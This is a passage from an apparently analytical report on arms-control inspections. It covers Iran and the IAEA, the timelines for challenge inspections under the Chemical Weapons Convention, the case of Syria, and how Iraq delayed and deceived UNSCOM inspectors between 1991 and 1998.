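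Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported. Iran also fears that what inspectors learn will reach its enemies. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and insisted that no one disclose or misuse what the IAEA knows.

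Some Iranian accusations go further. The Cradle's *IAEA an 'instrument for Israel,' secret documents seized by Iran reveal* relays a claim that Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA reached Israeli intelligence through secret channels, and that scientists were assassinated after the agency disclosed their names. The unproven claim rests on documents that Iran says it seized. But the worry about leaks is reasonable, because an attacker could learn from an inspector's description of a bombed plant which parts had survived.

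A country that really fears attack can still use the delay to hide something. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months and did not know where the uranium was.

Inspectors have never seen Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025 and agreed to a prompt visit, but the attacks began the next day. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains uranium.

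Particles will be much less useful at the bombed plants than they were at Turquzabad. Iran had declared that it was enriching uranium at those plants, so finding traces of it would prove nothing new. To establish that none of the 440.9 kilograms is missing, inspectors would have to find the containers and measure their contents, and Iran has had plenty of time to move the containers.

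## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection and must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing. By comparison, IAEA inspectors waited more than three and a half years to enter the building at Parchin. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, has had the power to conduct challenge inspections since 1997, but no member has ever requested one.

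### From request to entry

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets most of the timetable. A member state first sends a request to the OPCW's director-general and its 41-member Executive Council. The request gives the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the suspected violation, and the size and type of the site. The requesting country can withhold the site's location until later.

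The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it requires 31 votes, three-quarters of all members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Tucker notes that members who stay away in effect support the inspection, which goes ahead even if the council fails to meet in time.

At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the director-general must tell the host which site they will visit. Under the INF Treaty and New START, the host learned this only after the inspectors had landed.

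At the point of entry, the two sides discuss the perimeter, the boundary of the area to be inspected. The host can accept the requested boundary or propose another within 24 hours, but its alternative must contain the whole requested area. A larger area keeps the waiting inspectors further from a sensitive building and gives the host more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree, the host must take the team to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of the team's landing. They can negotiate there for another 72 hours, and if they don't reach agreement, the host's boundary applies.

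The table assumes the minimum notice and a host that uses all the time it is allowed.

| Step | Hours after notice, undeclared site | Hours after notice, declared plant |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors land | 12 | 12 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave | 24 | 24 |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 48 | 36 |
| Inspectors enter the site | 120 | 39 |
| Inspection ends | 204 | 123 |

The host must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands, and can lawfully delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after landing. With the minimum notice, the host can therefore have up to 120 hours, or five days, before inspectors enter. Earlier notice gives it longer. If the director-general gives notice 20 hours before landing, the host can have 128 hours. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran up to 24 days.

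The host may also hear of the request before the formal notice. In the fictional inspection that Tucker's workshop discussed, the United States sends its request to the council at 7:45 on a Monday morning. The accused country receives formal notice at 4:00 the next morning, and inspectors enter the site at 5:00 on Sunday. A friendly council member who passed on the request immediately would give the country 141 hours' warning instead of 121. The request does not name the site, but a country with an illegal weapons plant there could recognize it from the description of a commercial chemical complex of about 700 acres.

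Hosts have less time at declared sites because the boundary is already settled. They must bring inspectors there within 24 hours of landing and let them in within three hours of arrival. At declared laboratories and test sites for developing chemical weapons, they have up to 12 hours after arrival, for a total of 48 hours. But Part X's definition of a declared facility leaves out the ordinary plants that make most other organic chemicals, even though countries declare these too. Read literally, the definition gives these plants the same 120 hours as a secret site. Such plants accounted for 137 of the 200 industrial inspections that the OPCW (2025) reported for 2024.

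Hosts also get long notice of routine inspections. They have at least 48 hours before inspectors arrive at a plant handling Schedule 2 chemicals, which include weapons ingredients with limited commercial uses. They have 120 hours at ordinary chemical plants and at plants making Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry produces in bulk. A country can therefore have about as long to prepare a secret site for a challenge inspection as it has to prepare a fertiliser ingredient plant for a routine one, but challenge inspectors can spend the last three of those five days watching the site's gates.

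### What can leave during the wait

| Hours after notice | Who must watch the exits | What could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 24 | No one | Anything a truck can carry |
| 24 to 48 | The host | Anything the host leaves out of its own records |
| 48 to 120 | The inspectors | Papers and small objects, on foot or in private cars |

A host could send away a warehouse's entire stock of 400 drums of mustard agent in five truckloads during the first 24 hours without breaking any rule about the inspection itself. Possessing the agent is illegal, but the treaty has no equivalent of the movement restrictions that held missiles at a base. Part X requires only a record of what leaves, and monitoring must not unreasonably hamper a site's normal work. A ban on departures could shut down an innocent chemical plant, which may ship products every day.

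The host can do its own monitoring with traffic logs, photographs or video. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this "utterly lacking in credibility". A host that is hiding weapons can turn off the camera while a truck takes them away. A cooperative host could let a few inspectors go straight to the gates, and the workshop recommended an advance team large enough to cover every entrance. But the host can insist that the advance team wait at the airport for the other inspectors, and checking their equipment can take another four to six hours.

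Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can film the exits and search departing trucks, although the host can limit what they see inside. They cannot search people leaving the site or their private cars. During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when a shift ended. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This was a sensible way to look for tonnes of nerve agent, but it would have missed records taken home in a production manager's car.

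Watching the gates also cannot stop the host from burning papers or pouring chemicals down a drain. On arrival, inspectors can take air, soil, wastewater and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. The samples may reveal a hurried disposal, but enlarging the perimeter moves the strip further from the suspect building.

How long chemical traces last depends on the chemical, whereas uranium decays too slowly to matter for inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden) gives as its most encouraging example a bombed Kurdish village in Iraq, where a forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard agent more than four years later. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, although it can leave telltale compounds in wood and concrete. A factory that made sarin would probably be harder to clean in five days than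 a warehouse that had stored it in sealed drums, where there might be no traces to find.

Inspectors also have little time to analyse what they find. The OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyse at most about seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. The team would have to collect them in the first 36 of the 84 hours to be sure of getting results before it left. The fictional complex had about 50 buildings, so the team could not have sampled most of them. It could send more samples to outside laboratories, but the results might arrive after its right to follow them up had expired.

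### Managed access inside the site

A host using managed access can cover equipment, put papers away, and restrict which inspectors enter a room. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. At a pilot plant with a valuable new process, for instance, one inspector might walk through to check for weapons production while the rest of the team waits at the door.

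In the fictional inspection, the host said that a research laboratory was doing confidential government work and let the inspectors choose five of its 15 rooms at random to inspect. If one room contained illegal work, they had a one in three chance of choosing it. If three rooms did, their chance of finding at least one was 74 percent. The host had no time to move anything after the choice, as with the random opening of an SS-25 canister, but it had already had five days to clear all 15 rooms.

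The inspectors found five empty rooms with fume hoods. On the way out, their leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it, but the host refused because the inspectors had used up their five choices. Several workshop participants thought the team should have walked past every room with the doors open before choosing. Random selection works well for identical storage bunkers, but in a laboratory where one room has extra locks and ventilation, it prevents inspectors from using their best clues.

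Hosts can restrict chemical analysis too. The OPCW's instruments used "blinding" software to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest setting, it reported only whether a sample contained a Schedule 1 chemical (a weapon or close ingredient with few peaceful uses), not which one, so the chemist could not check the match. The software also ignored chemicals not on the treaty's lists, including any newly invented nerve agent. The workshop suggested letting the host watch a full analysis instead.

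Part X forbids using managed access to conceal a violation, but enforcing this would require knowing what is under each cover. Inspectors can report how much access they received and how far it let them do their job. Governments then have to decide how suspicious to be of a refusal.

### How "anytime, anywhere" became five days

The United States originally wanted much faster inspections. In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have given inspectors access within 24 hours of a request, with no right of refusal. People called this "anytime, anywhere" inspection, but the draft covered only sites that a government owned or controlled. Soviet diplomats objected that this would include nearly all Soviet industry but exclude many private American firms.

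After the Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in August 1987, American officials had to take seriously the prospect of foreign inspectors entering secret American weapons plants. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a weaker version that let hosts negotiate the perimeter and protect secrets inside it. British trial inspections had already tested ways to do this. The final terms, which negotiators agreed in 1992, kept the right to inspect anywhere and the ban on refusing inspections, but dropped the right to inspect at any time.

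American law also made speed difficult. If the owner of a private site refuses entry, the government must obtain a criminal warrant, and a site with three unwilling owners requires three warrants. Part X therefore takes account of a host's constitutional duties on searches and seizures. Tucker reports that the US Defense Department considered the full 108 hours an absolute right, though others disputed this.

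The negotiators also changed the wording on consultation before a request. According to Greengarden, an earlier text said members "shall make every effort" to resolve their doubts through consultation. The final text says they "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to do so, without affecting their right to request an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have nevertheless argued that a country must exhaust consultations first. The European Union disagrees, and the change of wording supports its view.

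The dispute matters because consultation can reveal the site to the host. If an accuser spends 30 days asking about a particular factory before it requests an inspection, the host's longest warning grows from 120 hours to 840. Skipping consultation preserves surprise, but the workshop participants warned that many governments would consider it an insult.

### Why no member has requested one

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request had come to light by November 2026. The threat of inspection did not deter Syria, which repeatedly used chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013. Accusations against other members have not led to requests either. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations by 2002, and Cuba had accused the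 United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay.

One explanation for the American restraint is that a request must include the information behind the suspicion. Tucker thought the United States might have been unwilling to expose its intelligence on Iran. The treaty sets no standard of proof, so an accuser can withhold its best evidence. But inspectors need precise directions, and a vague request would make it harder to persuade other governments and easier for the host to call the inspection abusive.

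A country that requests an inspection also risks the inspectors finding nothing, perhaps because the host has spent five days cleaning up. The host could then claim that the OPCW had cleared it. In the fictional case, the inspectors find no banned chemicals but leave with unanswered questions, and the host demands compensation. The requesting country may also face a retaliatory request to inspect its own military sites.

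Members have responded to chemical attacks in other ways. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Britain, Germany and Ukraine, often at the request of the country where the suspected attack took place. Inspectors on these missions can collect samples from victims and attack sites without accusing the host country of anything. The missions only partly replace challenge inspections, because they don't give inspectors the right to enter a factory in a country that denies making weapons.

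The alternatives help explain why there were no challenge inspections in the past decade, but not why there were none in the treaty's first 15 years. The fear of exposing intelligence and finding nothing better explains the whole period, and long disuse has increased that fear. Tucker's participants thought one or two challenge inspections a year would be healthy. After almost three decades without any, the first would be an international event, and the accuser would face pressure to produce a dramatic result.

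Calls for a challenge inspection continue. In February 2026, rights groups and the Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi urged OPCW members to ask Iran for clarification and, if its answer was inadequate, to authorise a challenge inspection, according to Iran International. They did not name the chemical agents they suspected. The FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the United States to hold Iran to account at the OPCW and suggested that Israel consider joining the treaty. Israel cannot currently request a challenge inspection because only members can do so.

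### What practice inspections have tested

At least eight countries had run trial challenge inspections by 2002, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. The trials exposed problems that the treaty's timetable does not show. In Brazil some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. In a British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had orders to collect intelligence. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

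British hosts also learned that too much help made inspectors suspect that someone was steering them. These lessons are useful for honest countries, but the trials are weaker evidence about catching a cheat, because they used teams of around ten people and the hosts were not trying to protect a real weapons programme.

The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised in Slovakia with live chemical agents. But some members have not made the basic arrangements for inspectors to arrive quickly. By the end of that month, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry, although a challenge request has to name one. Another 49 either issued visas for a year or less or had not supplied adequate visa information. Applying for visas after a request would delay the team and alert the host.

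### The argument over Syria

In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons, firing 76 missiles at one of them, a research centre at Barzah. Greengarden argues that the three countries had enough information to request a challenge inspection at Barzah, since they had enough to bomb it.

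OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah under a separate Executive Council decision that ordered two inspections a year with unfettered access to every building. In January 2017 the OPCW gave Syria ten days' notice of the first visit. Syria postponed it, citing security, and the inspectors arrived in late February, more than five weeks after the notice. They did not see every area. The inspectors found no evidence of a violation on that visit or the next, in November.

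A challenge inspection would have required Syria to give inspectors access within 108 hours of their landing, allowed an American observer to attend and put inspectors at the exits. Greengarden concludes that exit monitoring would have stopped Syria from moving weapons out undetected. This is too optimistic, because Syria could have sent trucks out unrecorded for 24 hours after the notice and would then have recorded the exits itself for up to another 24. Greengarden also expects that Syria would have proposed a much narrower perimeter, which Part X does not allow.

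The Executive Council would probably not have blocked the request. Eleven members could have prevented the 31 votes needed to block it, and Greengarden counts 12 likely supporters of the request. A joint request by several countries might have made retaliation less likely. The bigger obstacle was Syria, which had already delayed inspectors despite an order for unfettered access and could have cited security again. A refusal would have been a clear violation, but Russia was using its Security Council veto to protect Syria from punishment.

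An inspection that found no violation might have helped President Bashar al-Assad claim innocence. Greengarden replies that the treaty allows repeated requests, so one clean result need not be final. But each request would have given Syria new warning, and governments that had struggled to agree on a first inspection might not have supported a second.

Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities gave inspectors access. The OPCW (2025) said it had no doubt that the old government had continuously tried to mislead it about the extent of the weapons programme. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 inspectors searched undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. A challenge inspection of Barzah in 2018 would not have found weapons hidden elsewhere in the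 country. The state requesting an inspection would have had to name the right site, and Syria could have loaded bombs and rockets onto trucks before the inspectors landed.

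## Iraq, 1991–1998: formal notice and blocked access

UN inspectors in Iraq could inspect any site at any time, a right that the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave up. The inspectors did not have to name a site before they reached it, and Iraq could not lawfully make them wait outside. Iraq often did so anyway, and these delays gave it much of the time that a treaty's notice period would have given it.

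### The right to arrive without notice

Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire that followed Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and the means of making them. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where. The resolution created UNSCOM to check the declaration, look for anything missing from it and supervise the destruction. The IAEA sent a team to do the same for nuclear weapons, and UNSCOM designated the undeclared sites for that team to inspect. Economic sanctions would remain until Iraq had disarmed.

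UN officials set out the inspectors' powers, which the resolution had not specified, in an exchange of letters with Iraq that took effect on 14 May 1991. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) explains that inspectors could move around Iraq "without advance notice", enter any site, copy any record and interview officials. In August 1991 Resolution 707 demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", as quoted by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion.

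Even so, Iraq knew that inspectors were in the country and roughly what they were looking for, but not which sites they would visit over the next two weeks or so. Tucker writes that teams assembled in Bahrain and flew to an air base west of Baghdad, and that the chief inspector then met Iraqi officials to explain the mission's purpose. Iraqi escorts travelled with the inspectors, who took roundabout routes to hide their destination. On arrival, the inspectors typically told staff at the site not to leave until the search was over.

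Inspectors had the right to arrive without notice, but Iraq had time to remove evidence before the first teams came. Biological inspectors reached a laboratory at Salman Pak in August 1991, four months after Resolution 687. Two weeks before they arrived, Iraqi crews had torn down the buildings that housed fermenters and a chamber for testing germ aerosols. The crews crushed the chamber, dumped it several kilometres away and bulldozed the site, where the inspectors found ash and melted ring binders.

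The table shows how long Iraq held up inspectors on seven later or better-documented visits, and what came of each.

| Date | Site | Wait to get in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Abu Ghraib barracks | Until the trucks had left | Equipment gone, but photographed later at Fallujah |
| September 1991 | Nuclear Design Center, Baghdad | None, but four days to get out | Inspectors kept weapon documents |
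| July 1992 | Agriculture Ministry | At least 17 days | Signs that Iraq had removed items |
| March 1996 | Irrigation Ministry | 18 hours | A burning incinerator |
| 17 September 1997 | A "sensitive" site in Baghdad | 50 minutes | Inspectors filmed staff burning papers |
| September 1997 | Food laboratory | None | Two briefcases of security service papers |
| July 1998 | Air Force headquarters | More than an hour | Inspectors found a document, and Iraq took it back |

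### A day's notice, then none

At first the IAEA's inspectors did not use their new right. David Kay, who led the team in June 1991, describes its first week in *What It Took*, a set of interviews by the American documentary series Frontline. The team followed the agency's pre-war practice and gave Iraq a day's notice of each area it wanted to see. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors in, and the material disappeared.

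The team was looking for calutrons, machines that use electromagnets to enrich uranium. Iraq had moved several of the magnets, each 4.5 metres across, on flatbed trucks from its main nuclear research centre to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, just west of Baghdad. Inspectors glimpsed them on the way, but Iraq kept the team out of the barracks, and the trucks had gone by the time it got in. UNSCOM used American satellite intelligence to follow the trucks to a military transport base at Fallujah, and passed the location to the team over a secure link.

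On 28 June the inspectors arrived at Fallujah without notice. The base commander had no orders to admit them, but he let four of them climb a 50-metre water tower just inside the gate. About 90 seconds into their video, a cloud of dust rose at the back of the base as the trucks raced for a small rear exit. Analysts of aerial photographs had told Kay there was no rear exit. Some of the inspectors drove round the base and photographed the calutrons while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads.

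A day's notice had given Iraq enough time to hide machines that were already on trucks. At Fallujah, Iraq had time to start the engines but not to get the trucks out of sight. According to Kay, the photographs also ended an argument inside the IAEA, where senior officials had wanted to declare Iraq in compliance because the first mission had found everything Iraq said it had. Two days later Iraq formed a high-level committee to decide what to do, and on 7 July it declared its nuclear programme, according to a 1998 UNSCOM briefing reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008).

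### Fifteen hours' warning of a helicopter

Inspectors could drive to sites around Baghdad, but they needed helicopters to reach distant ones. In September 1991 Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters, then yielded later that month under pressure from the Security Council. Citing safety, it still demanded 15 hours' notice for flights to distant undeclared sites.

To keep the target secret, inspectors declared a large block of airspace instead of a destination. This gave limited protection because Iraq knew which sites in the block had something to hide. Suppose a block contains 40 military sites and Iraq has hidden a missile launcher at one of them. Iraq doesn't need to guess which site the inspectors will visit, because it can drive the launcher away within 15 hours and leave the other 39 sites alone. If the flight plan covers a different block, Iraq can leave the launcher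 where it is.

Iraq found other ways to slow inspectors. At Salman Pak, soldiers put live munitions and a radioactive source in bunkers due for inspection, and the team had to wait for a nuclear expert to check the source. When inspectors wanted to dig up a nearby field for buried biological bombs, Muslim clergymen spent two hours pleading that it was a graveyard. The inspectors eventually dug and found nothing incriminating. In June 1997, Iraqi officials on board UNSCOM helicopters interfered with four flights.

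### Stand-offs over documents

In September 1991 Kay's team searched for the records of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. A defector had reported that Iraq was gathering them in one place, and by early September the inspectors thought they knew where. They entered the building in Baghdad before anyone could stop them and found the papers.

In one of the papers, an order from two weeks before the visit, the building's head of security was warned that Kay was coming and told to remove all sensitive documents. He had written at the bottom that he could not do it in the time. Iraq presumably wanted to keep the programme's archive. Clean-up can then take weeks instead of hours, because sorting and moving a whole archive takes much longer than burning it.

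Iraqi officials seized some of the documents. The inspectors refused to hand over a second set, so Iraq held all 43 inspectors in the car park for four days. Kay gave interviews to broadcasters around the world by satellite telephone. Iraq let the team leave with the papers after the president of the Security Council threatened that member states would enforce the inspectors' rights. The stand-off gave Iraq no chance to remove evidence, because it began after the inspectors already had the documents.

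In July 1992, Iraq refused to let inspectors into the Agriculture Ministry. UNSCOM had intelligence that the building held records of the missile programme. Tucker says the stand-off lasted 17 days, while a United Nations chronology dates Iraq's refusal from 6 to 29 July. The Security Council declared the refusal a material breach of Resolution 687, and Iraq gave in only under threat of military action. The inspectors' findings inside were consistent with Iraq having removed items during the stand-off.

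There were no more major stand-offs until March 1996, when Iraq delayed a team looking for missile parts and documents at five sites. The longest delay was at the Irrigation Ministry. The inspectors camped outside for 18 hours and photographed everyone who went in or out, until UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed that part of the team could search the building. Inside they found an incinerator burning. Iraq's ambassador to the UN said that "every building has some kind of smoke coming out", but Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, admitted that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed.

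Three days later the same team waited 11 hours outside a Republican Guard barracks where the United States suspected Iraq of keeping banned missile launchers. A delay this long should matter less for launchers than for papers, as long as inspectors are watching the exits.

### Why Iraq called some sites sensitive

The confrontations resumed because UNSCOM had changed what it was looking for. In August 1995 the former head of Iraq's weapons industry fled to Jordan, and Iraq then handed over a huge collection of hidden documents. UNSCOM concluded that an organised system had concealed the documents, and it began searching for that system. The search led to the intelligence services and to the Special Republican Guard, which also protected President Saddam Hussein.

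In June 1996 Iraq refused to let inspectors into four of the six sites they wanted to see, on grounds of national security. The Security Council demanded immediate access on 12 June, and Iraq turned the inspectors away again the next day. Ekéus flew to Baghdad and on 22 June settled the dispute with special procedures for sites that Iraq considered sensitive. These belonged to three intelligence and security services, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard. An inspection was meant to go as follows:

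1. The inspectors arrive without notice and Iraq declares the site sensitive.
2. Iraq stops all movement inside, while the inspectors watch the exits from the ground and from helicopters.
3. The inspectors wait for a senior Iraqi official.
4. A small group of inspectors, four in one 1997 case, goes in.

Iraq based its objections on sovereignty and security. The May 1991 letters and later resolutions let inspectors go anywhere, but the UN had also promised to respect Iraq's sovereignty. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, notes in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that this promise suggested some limits to the inspections. The security argument was more concrete, because an inspector who walked through a guard barracks would learn how the guards protected the president, and many of UNSCOM's inspectors and aircraft came from countries that had recently bombed Iraq.

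Aziz complained that UNSCOM's work was a cover for finding out how Iraq protected its leaders, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the later war. He was particularly suspicious of Scott Ritter, an American inspector. In an October 1997 letter, held in the UN Archives, Iraq also objected to UNSCOM's use of an American U-2 spy plane and offered an Iraqi aircraft instead.

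UNSCOM called the spying allegations baseless in 1996. Yet the journalist Barton Gellman told Frontline that UNSCOM later worked with the United States, Israel and Britain to record the encrypted radio traffic of Iraqi security forces during inspections. UNSCOM wanted to use the recordings to find hidden weapons, but they could also have helped anyone planning to kill Saddam Hussein. Iraq's fear was therefore reasonable, but it was also a convenient excuse, because the units that guarded the president had helped to hide documents and missile parts. Inspectors could not investigate this concealment without learning something about the president's security.

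Ekéus defended the compromise to the British inquiry. According to the inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he said that the procedures caused some delay but left inspectors in control of the exits, and that only the United States and Britain objected on the Security Council. A US Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, says he believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. It adds that Iraq then used the procedures to delay inspectors and limit what they saw.

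### How the procedures failed

Like the movement restrictions in the missile treaties, the ban on all movement inside a site was a sound rule for large objects. But it relied on Iraq to stop its own staff from moving things indoors, out of sight of helicopters and inspectors at the gate.

Iraq broke the agreement within a month. On 16 and 18 July 1996 it stopped inspectors on the road to a Special Republican Guard site, saying the route crossed "presidential areas". It invited them to visit on 21 July, five days after the first refusal. Iraq acknowledged that vehicle movements near the site might have looked suspicious, but said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles.

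In September 1997 a team looking for chemical and biological weapons saw Iraqi staff break the freeze at three sites. At the first, on 13 September, an Iraqi officer aboard a helicopter manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving inside the site. Four days later, at a site in central Baghdad, inspectors waited 50 minutes for the senior official to arrive. While they waited, they filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping cans of ash into a nearby river.

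The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) concedes that UNSCOM could not know what Iraq had destroyed. Aziz called the first incidents small and unintended, and said he had ordered his staff to follow the procedures. The film from 17 September is hard to reconcile with his account. But it does not prove that the papers concerned weapons, since an intelligence service might burn papers to protect other secrets.

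The sites where Iraq blocked access were exceptional. UNSCOM's resident inspectors made more than 700 visits in the six months to October 1997, mostly to check factories and laboratories with civilian uses, and reported relatively few incidents. They did find missing keys, unreported movements of equipment, and staff who hid things after the team had arrived.

### Through the back door

In September 1997, Diane Seaman, an American microbiologist, led one of these ordinary inspections, an unannounced visit to a food laboratory. It produced a find that the searches of sensitive sites had not. Ritter told Frontline that inspectors normally arrived at the front of a building, shook hands and had tea with the director before looking around. Nobody had counted this as notice, but it gave the staff upstairs several minutes to clear their desks.

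Seaman skipped the tea and went straight up the back stairs, where two men coming down with briefcases tried to bar the door and run. She caught them and took the briefcases, which contained papers from the Special Security Organization, the service that protected the government's most sensitive secrets. Some concerned the service's "biological activity" and mentioned gas gangrene. She had a colleague drive the briefcases away before a larger group of Iraqis arrived to demand them back.

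Ritter believed that Iraq had made a weapon from the bacterium that causes gas gangrene. The bacterium is also a common cause of food poisoning, so a food laboratory could have had an innocent reason to test for it. The papers justified further questions but did not prove that there was a weapons programme. The men might have escaped with the papers if Seaman had spent even five minutes in the director's office.

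The follow-up was less successful. UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, authorised a night inspection of a building in the presidential area of Baghdad where the Special Security Organization had offices. A convoy of about 14 vehicles set out, but a guard aimed his rifle at Ritter's car, others readied machine guns and rocket launchers further up the road, and Iraq refused to let the inspectors continue.

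### Eight presidential sites

Iraq later closed whole areas to inspectors. In September and October 1997 it turned them away from three places it called presidential sites and declared off limits. On 29 October it demanded that UNSCOM's American staff leave, and two weeks later it expelled them. Most of the other inspectors also withdrew, returning on 21 November after Russia brokered a deal. Iraq still insisted that eight presidential sites were closed.

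The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, sent surveyors to map the eight sites in February 1998 and then went to Baghdad. In a memorandum signed on 23 February, Iraq again promised unrestricted access. In return, the UN agreed to special procedures for the eight sites. A separate group headed by the diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala would enter them, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors.

The group finished its first visits on 4 April, about six months after Iraq had first turned inspectors away. In that time Iraq could have removed anything except contamination in the walls, so finding nothing in a palace was very weak evidence that nothing had been there. The visits were more useful for establishing that no part of Iraq was legally closed to inspectors. In May UNSCOM reported that access had improved enough to lift a travel ban on Iraqi officials.

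Inspectors who got into a building could still find nothing left to see. Gellman describes one of Ritter's last inspections, at a headquarters of the Special Security Organization that had been closed to him. The lights went out as he drove up. The inspectors walked the corridors with torches and found a man in each office with a clean desk, a few sharp pencils and some empty folders. When they asked what he did, he said he registered marriages.

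### The Air Force document

On 18 July 1998, inspectors waited more than an hour before entering the headquarters of the Iraqi Air Force. According to the Iraq Inquiry, they still found a document on the use of four types of "special" munitions, the Iraqi term for chemical and biological weapons.

UNSCOM badly needed such a record because Iraq had provided no documents to support its declaration that it used about 101,000 filled chemical munitions between 1981 and 1988. If the air force had used fewer bombs than Iraq claimed, some of the unused bombs might still have existed. The headquarters staff had more time than the people who burned files on 17 September 1997, but they still left this paper behind. An hour is enough to destroy a document only if staff know which one to destroy, and those at the headquarters may have overlooked this one or not realised that it mattered.

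The chief inspector could examine the document only briefly before an Iraqi official took it back, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*. Iraq would not let the inspectors copy it or take it away. The two sides agreed to seal it and leave it with the Iraqi agency that dealt with UNSCOM.

Kay's team had faced the same demand in 1991 and left with its papers because the Security Council was united behind the team. Kay recalls that Cuba and Yemen, neither of them friendly to the United States, were the first to speak in his support. By 1998 the Council was divided. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that the Council had not declared Iraq in material breach since 1993. Iraq promised to go through the Air Force document with Butler on his next visit to Baghdad. On 5 August it halted UNSCOM's disarmament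 work, and at the end of October it also stopped cooperating with the monitoring of its factories.

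## Iraq's intelligence on the inspectors' targets

Stand-offs at the gate gave Iraq time, but they also led to complaints to the Security Council. Spying on the inspectors could give it as much time without a confrontation, since staff who learned the target the night before could clear the building and then let the inspectors in. UNSCOM came to believe that Iraq often knew where inspectors were going, and Iraqi officers later confirmed some of this. But Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, so an empty building did not necessarily mean that staff had been warned.

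### Sites swept clean

Inspectors found a great deal in their first surprise inspections of undeclared sites. Tucker writes that after 1992 they repeatedly found nothing at places where national intelligence agencies expected missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or nuclear material. Iraqi crews had cleaned several sites so thoroughly that they seemed to have been expecting the inspectors. Tucker concluded that Iraq had learned the targets in advance.

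A clean building is weak evidence that the inspectors' plans had leaked, because it doesn't show when or why someone cleaned that building. Iraq knew which of its sites held things it wanted to hide, so it could have guessed where inspectors would go, or cleaned all of those sites in 1991. Warm ashes would have suggested a recent warning, but Iraq could also have burned material after a lucky guess.

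Poor leads could also explain the empty sites, even if the inspectors had kept their targets secret. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) quoted a UN official who would have sent a team every week but did not know where to send it. A former inspector later recalled in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that UNSCOM had used up its good intelligence and that fewer defectors were coming forward.

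### Hussein Kamel and the interpreter

Better evidence came from Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of weapons production. His flight to Jordan in August 1995 led Iraq to hand over its hidden documents. When Kamel met UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, in Amman, he recognised Ekéus's interpreter as a spy he himself had placed in UNSCOM. He swore at the man and refused to talk in front of him. Tucker takes the story from the German magazine Der Spiegel.

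Kamel was in a good position to know, because he had once run the Special Security Organization and had organised much of the concealment. If the account is accurate, Iraq had an agent beside the most senior person in UNSCOM, but the agent did not necessarily know where inspectors were going. As an interpreter at high-level meetings, he would have heard what UNSCOM suspected and which Iraqi answers it doubted. That would have helped Iraq decide what to admit, but he might never have seen an inspection plan.

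### What Iraqi officers told investigators

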